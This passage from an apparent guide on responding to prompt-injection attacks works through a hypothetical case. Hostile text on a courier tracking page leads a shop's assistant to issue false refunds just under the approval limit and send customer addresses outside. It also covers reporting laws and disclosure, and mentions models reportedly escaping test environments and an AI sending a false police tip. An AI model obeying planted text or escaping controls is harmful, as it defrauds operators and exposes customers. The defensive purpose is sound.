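The search should cover logs from well before the report's publication date, since attackers may have known the method first. Suppose the provider searches 90 days of logs and finds 60,000 requests that opened a tracking page. A typical request used 400 reasoning tokens, but 130 used more than 4,000, and 118 of those concerned parcels from the same sender. If the provider still has copies of the pages, an engineer should read them and start the incident procedure if they contain hostile text.

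Many results will have innocent explanations. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Searches that find nothing should also go in the provider's log of reported attacks, with the period, the fields searched and anything the search could not cover. For example, if the provider had deleted the text from the first 60 days, it could still check costs for that period but not what the pages had contained. The engineer can then save the search as a daily alert to catch later attempts too.

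## Responding to an attack and reporting it

The provider needs to decide in advance who will do what if an engineer finds in the logs that the assistant has been reading hostile text. Many companies have a tested plan for stolen passwords or ransomware, but according to *Thought for the week* (Hengesbaugh, 2026), few have updated it for AI.

### The practices of October 2026

NIST, NSA and CISA published the newest official advice, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), on 16 October. It sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages.

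| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get staff and the organisation ready |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; test and protect the monitors |
| Respond | Collect, keep and analyse evidence; limit the harm and shut down unwanted activity |
| Recover | Check and strengthen the controls before the agent resumes work |
| Report | Coordinate with the people affected; notify the government; inform the public |

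Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the agencies wrote the practices after a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. The practices therefore focus on "control incidents", in which an agent breaks its operator's limits without instructions from the operator or an attacker. In a footnote, the agencies count actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor as instructed, so they would class a false refund caused by hostile text as an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

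In a press release of 20 October, NSA (2026) described the scope more loosely. It defined control incidents as significant actions outside the user's intent, which would include many prompt injections, and urged every organisation that uses such systems to adopt the practices. The document itself is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say it may also suit companies that deploy them.

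The shop's provider can use the practices whether the assistant obeyed an attacker or went wrong by itself. On the first morning, its staff won't know which happened, so they should begin with the same steps in both cases.

The agencies want companies to prepare by restricting what AI agents can reach, writing down the response to each likely scenario, and building a quick way to stop an agent. They also recommend severity scores and drills. In a drill, the provider could time how long it takes to switch off the refund tool. If the assistant were issuing 14 false refunds every 20 minutes, it would issue another 28 during a 40-minute delay.

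For detection, the agencies warn against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in October that leading developers did almost exactly that, because people couldn't read so much data. The shop can monitor its most serious risk with a simpler tool, a program that only counts refunds. Hostile text that misleads the assistant might also mislead an LLM that checks the assistant by reading the same text, but it can't mislead the counting program.

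### One incident, hour by hour

Suppose the provider launched the assistant with the refund tool and an order lookup that could read every customer's orders. Someone then puts hostile text on the courier's tracking page. The details below are invented.

| Time | Stage | What the provider does |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 09:40 | Detect | Receives an alert about 14 refunds in 20 minutes, each just under the $200 that requires approval |
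| 09:50 | Respond | Switches off refunds, order lookup, the web page reader and memory, and replaces the keys these tools use |
| 10:15 | Respond | Stops automatic deletion, and copies the logs, prompts, settings, memory notes and saved tracking pages to storage that the assistant can't change |
| 10:30 | Report | Phones the shop with the little it knows |
| 11:00–16:00 | Respond | Traces every action since the assistant first read the hostile text on Thursday, and finds 31 false refunds worth $5,900 and the addresses of 60 customers sent to an outside website |
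| 16:00 | Report | Gives the shop these figures, and warns the courier and the model's supplier |
| Sunday | Recover | Restores the memory and document store from Wednesday's backup, then adds back genuine changes that somebody has checked |
| Monday to Wednesday | Recover | Limits the lookup to the signed-in customer's orders, replaces the web page with the courier's data feed, and sets a daily refund limit |
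| Thursday | Recover | Repeats the attack and variations on it in a copy of the assistant |
| Friday | Recover | Lets the assistant answer questions about orders again, but leaves refunds to staff |

The engineer withdraws the permissions first because this stops the losses before anyone knows the cause. The assistant can still answer questions about opening hours. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that a company that can't see why its system acted may misjudge how much damage was done and suspend far more than it needs to. If each tool has its own switch, the engineer can turn off only the one responsible. If the engineer can't tell which tool that is, it is still better to turn everything off for an hour.

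Staff should save the evidence next because it can disappear. The courier may clean up its page by lunchtime, and the provider's saved copy could then be the only proof of what the assistant read. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the agencies also recommend a root-cause analysis and logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. Staff shouldn't treat the assistant's own explanation as evidence. If they ask why it issued a refund, it will probably write something plausible, but that text is a new output and not a record of what happened on Thursday.

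Restoring the backup removes any hostile text that the assistant copied into its memory.

The agencies want senior managers to hear about the risks and then take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. The manager who decides on release at the provider should therefore also decide on Friday's restart. That manager could ask whether refunds need an agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, since these may carry less risk. An ordinary returns form would handle most refunds.

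### What is different when the system uses AI

The general American guide to incident response is NIST's Special Publication 800-61, most recently revised by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues. In an abstract for the workshop that NIST (2026) held in May, Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, accepts the guide's framework but says every phase needs rethinking when attackers target a model or an agent. NIST has since listed an update of the guide among its future work.

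Engineers often can't reproduce what happened. Suppose the provider's testers replay Thursday's hostile text 100 times in the copy and it triggers a refund seven times. If they had tried only ten times, they would have had about a 48% chance of seeing no refund, and might have blamed something else. The supplier may also have updated the model since Thursday, so the true rate that day could have been higher or lower than 7%. The team therefore has to rely on its records more than it would after an ordinary software fault, and repeat the test many times before and after the repair.

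A patch usually can't fix an LLM's vulnerability to hostile text, because nobody can supply a version that is certain to ignore such text. LiteLLM's developers, by contrast, could replace the compromised package with a clean version, and a customer who installed it knew that the malicious code was gone. The provider's repair removes the page and restricts the lookup, but a new tool could bring the same weakness back.

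Recovery can take much longer if a model has been trained on the attacker's data. Suppose the provider had fine-tuned its model on Friday with conversations from Thursday, including the attacker's. Deleting those conversations would not change the model's parameters. If the provider had kept the previous model, it could switch back the same day. Otherwise it might need a week to check the data, three days to retrain and two weeks to test, leaving customers without an assistant for more than three weeks. Keeping the last few models is a small burden by comparison.

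### Receiving reports from outside

The shop's customers or an independent researcher may notice a problem before the provider does. The October practices include a channel for outsiders to report problems, and coordination with the people an incident affects. But Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is reasonable in one respect, because the practices are voluntary and a victim can't insist that a company follow them.

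A small company can set up a reporting channel in a day. It needs an e-mail address that somebody reads every working day and a web page that explains how to report a weakness. Many companies also put the address in a standard file called security.txt, where researchers know to look for it. The web page should ask for reports about the assistant's behaviour as well as software faults, because researchers may otherwise assume that prompt injection doesn't count.

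Researchers also need terms that protect them legally when they test, since breaking into a system without permission is a crime in many countries. The provider could promise not to take legal action against anyone who uses only their own accounts, takes no money, and stops as soon as they see another person's data. The provider can give permission only for what it controls, so a researcher who sends hostile text through the courier's page also needs the courier's consent, and the model's supplier may have its own rules. The provider can avoid most of these difficulties by offering a test copy with invented customer accounts.

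Rewards attract more reports, including many poor ones. The provider could pay according to the damage a weakness allows, for example $100 for revealing the system prompt and $2,000 for obtaining another customer's address. It should ask researchers how many times they tried the attack and how often it worked, so that an engineer knows how many times to repeat it before rejecting the report.

The two sides should then agree on a publication date, because without one a company can delay indefinitely. Normally, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, gives a company 90 days to fix one, and the CERT Coordination Center in the United States publishes after 45 days. For prompt injection, the date should depend on when the company can limit the damage, because it may never be able to remove the weakness. The shop's provider could switch off a dangerous tool within an hour,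 so it would have no good reason to ask for five months.

### How much to publish

Security researchers have long disagreed about how much detail to include in reports of an attack. Those who favour full publication argue that without the exact input, other developers can't test their own systems and outsiders can't check a company's claim to have fixed the problem. Experience with AI supports their argument. The developers of twelve defences had published how the defences worked, which allowed Nasr and colleagues to show that they were weak.

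The argument for withholding details is stronger for AI than for ordinary software. When a company publishes a software flaw along with its fix, users can protect themselves by updating. Hostile text may keep working for months and, as Dziemian and colleagues found, often works against other models too. A published example could therefore help attackers target thousands of systems whose owners don't know about it.

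Withholding the text of an attack delays other attackers less than it used to, because they can use AI to work out the attack from a partial description. The best compromise is to publish quickly what the attacker needed access to, what was lost, how often the attack worked and what limited the damage. The provider can send the exact text privately to the model's supplier and to other developers who can test with it. Outsiders would still have to rely partly on the provider's word, so an independent tester should also receive the text.

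Companies may also have less admirable reasons for not reporting an attack. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew at the time could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident. The provider should involve a lawyer early, but customers still need enough information to protect themselves.

### Legal duties to report

No single law covers every attack on an AI system. The table shows the law as of early December 2026 and applies it to the shop's incident. It includes the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, because a leak of addresses is more likely to trigger the GDPR than any law about AI.

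| Law | Who must report | What triggers it | Deadline | The shop's incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | A critical safety incident, such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | No |
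| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | The model's provider | A serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code of practice | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | A serious incident, such as death or serious damage to health or property | Normally 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread harm | No |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting since 11 September 2026 | Makers of software and hardware products sold in the EU | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report later | Only if the assistant is part of a product, such as a phone app |
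| GDPR | The organisation that decides how to use the personal data, here the shop | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | Yes, if the data fall under EU law |

The first three rows don't apply because the provider rents its model and nobody suffered the kind of harm those laws describe. Parcel tracking isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. In any case, the EU agreed in 2026 to postpone its main rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

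The provider learned at 16:00 on Saturday that someone had exploited the order lookup. If it also sells a phone app in the EU that includes the assistant, it would have to send a first warning by 16:00 on Sunday, so it could not wait for its lawyer to return on Monday. A fuller notice would be due by 16:00 on Tuesday. The shop would have to notify the data protection authority by Tuesday afternoon at the latest.

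Suppose thieves copy the parameters of a large laboratory's frontier model but injure nobody and expose no personal data. California's law counts such a theft as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. In Europe, a laboratory that had signed the code of practice would have to report the theft within five days.

Most of these deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, so they do little to help victims if the company is slow to notice. Hoefer describes how an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected the incident in late September and told the police in early October. The company might have met a 15-day deadline even though it contacted the police more than two months after they received the tip.

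US federal policy is also changing. According to Hoefer, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said in October that AI developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process. Frontier model developers should check for new instructions before relying only on the voluntary practices.

### Sharing without a legal duty

Most attacks on small companies will fall outside the AI laws, so agencies depend on voluntary reports to learn about them. In January 2025 CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which explains what to include in a report about an AI incident or weakness and how CISA may analyse and share the report. CISA prepared for this with exercises, the first of which, according to SecurityWeek, brought together more than 50 experts from government and industry, partly to find better ways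 to share information.

For that exercise, CISA defined an AI incident as one that endangers a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability and disrupts it enough to require intervention. The shop's false refunds fit this definition but not October's definition of a control incident. Anyone who adds up "AI incidents" from different agencies could therefore count the same attack twice or miss it. The provider can avoid some of this confusion by describing what happened as well as choosing a category.

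The provider should also say who may see its report. Security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how widely recipients may share information. TLP:CLEAR, the label on the October practices, allows anyone to share the document. TLP:AMBER restricts it to the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know. The provider could send the full account under TLP:AMBER and a shorter one, without the hostile text or the shop's name, under TLP:CLEAR.

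Companies sometimes hesitate to report attacks because they fear lawsuits. In the United States, a 2015 law protected companies that shared information about cyber threats in certain ways, but Congress let it lapse in October 2025 and then revived it only temporarily. The provider's lawyer should check whether the protection is in force on the day of the report.

Reports of failed attacks are worth sharing too. If the daily limit had blocked all but one of the refunds, the shop would have lost less than $200, but a company without such a limit could learn just as much from the attack. The October practices provide for sharing near-misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA, though they define near-misses only for control incidents.

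### From one firm's incident to a public warning

The attack on the shop can help protect others only if somebody notices it, the shop or its provider reports it, and the report reaches a body that can use it. That body then has to publish a warning, and an engineer elsewhere has to read it and recognise the same weakness. If each of these five steps happened 70% of the time, independently of the others, all five would happen for only about 17% of attacks. The 70% is an invented figure, and probably too high for small companies.

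Reporting can fail at any of these points. The shop might treat the refunds as ordinary fraud and never check what the assistant had read. A contract might forbid the provider from discussing its customer's losses. Even a provider willing to report might not know whom to tell, since NIST says it still needs to clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. A vulnerability database may have no category for hostile text. An agency may wait for similar cases before it warns anyone, and it may never receive them if other shops don't report theirs.

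The provider can make up for some of this by sending the short account on the same day to its national cybersecurity agency, the model's supplier, the courier, and the incident databases run for the public and by MITRE. The courier is easy to forget but may be the most useful recipient, because it can stop showing text written by strangers on its tracking pages. That would protect every other shop whose assistant reads those pages, including shops that never see the warning.
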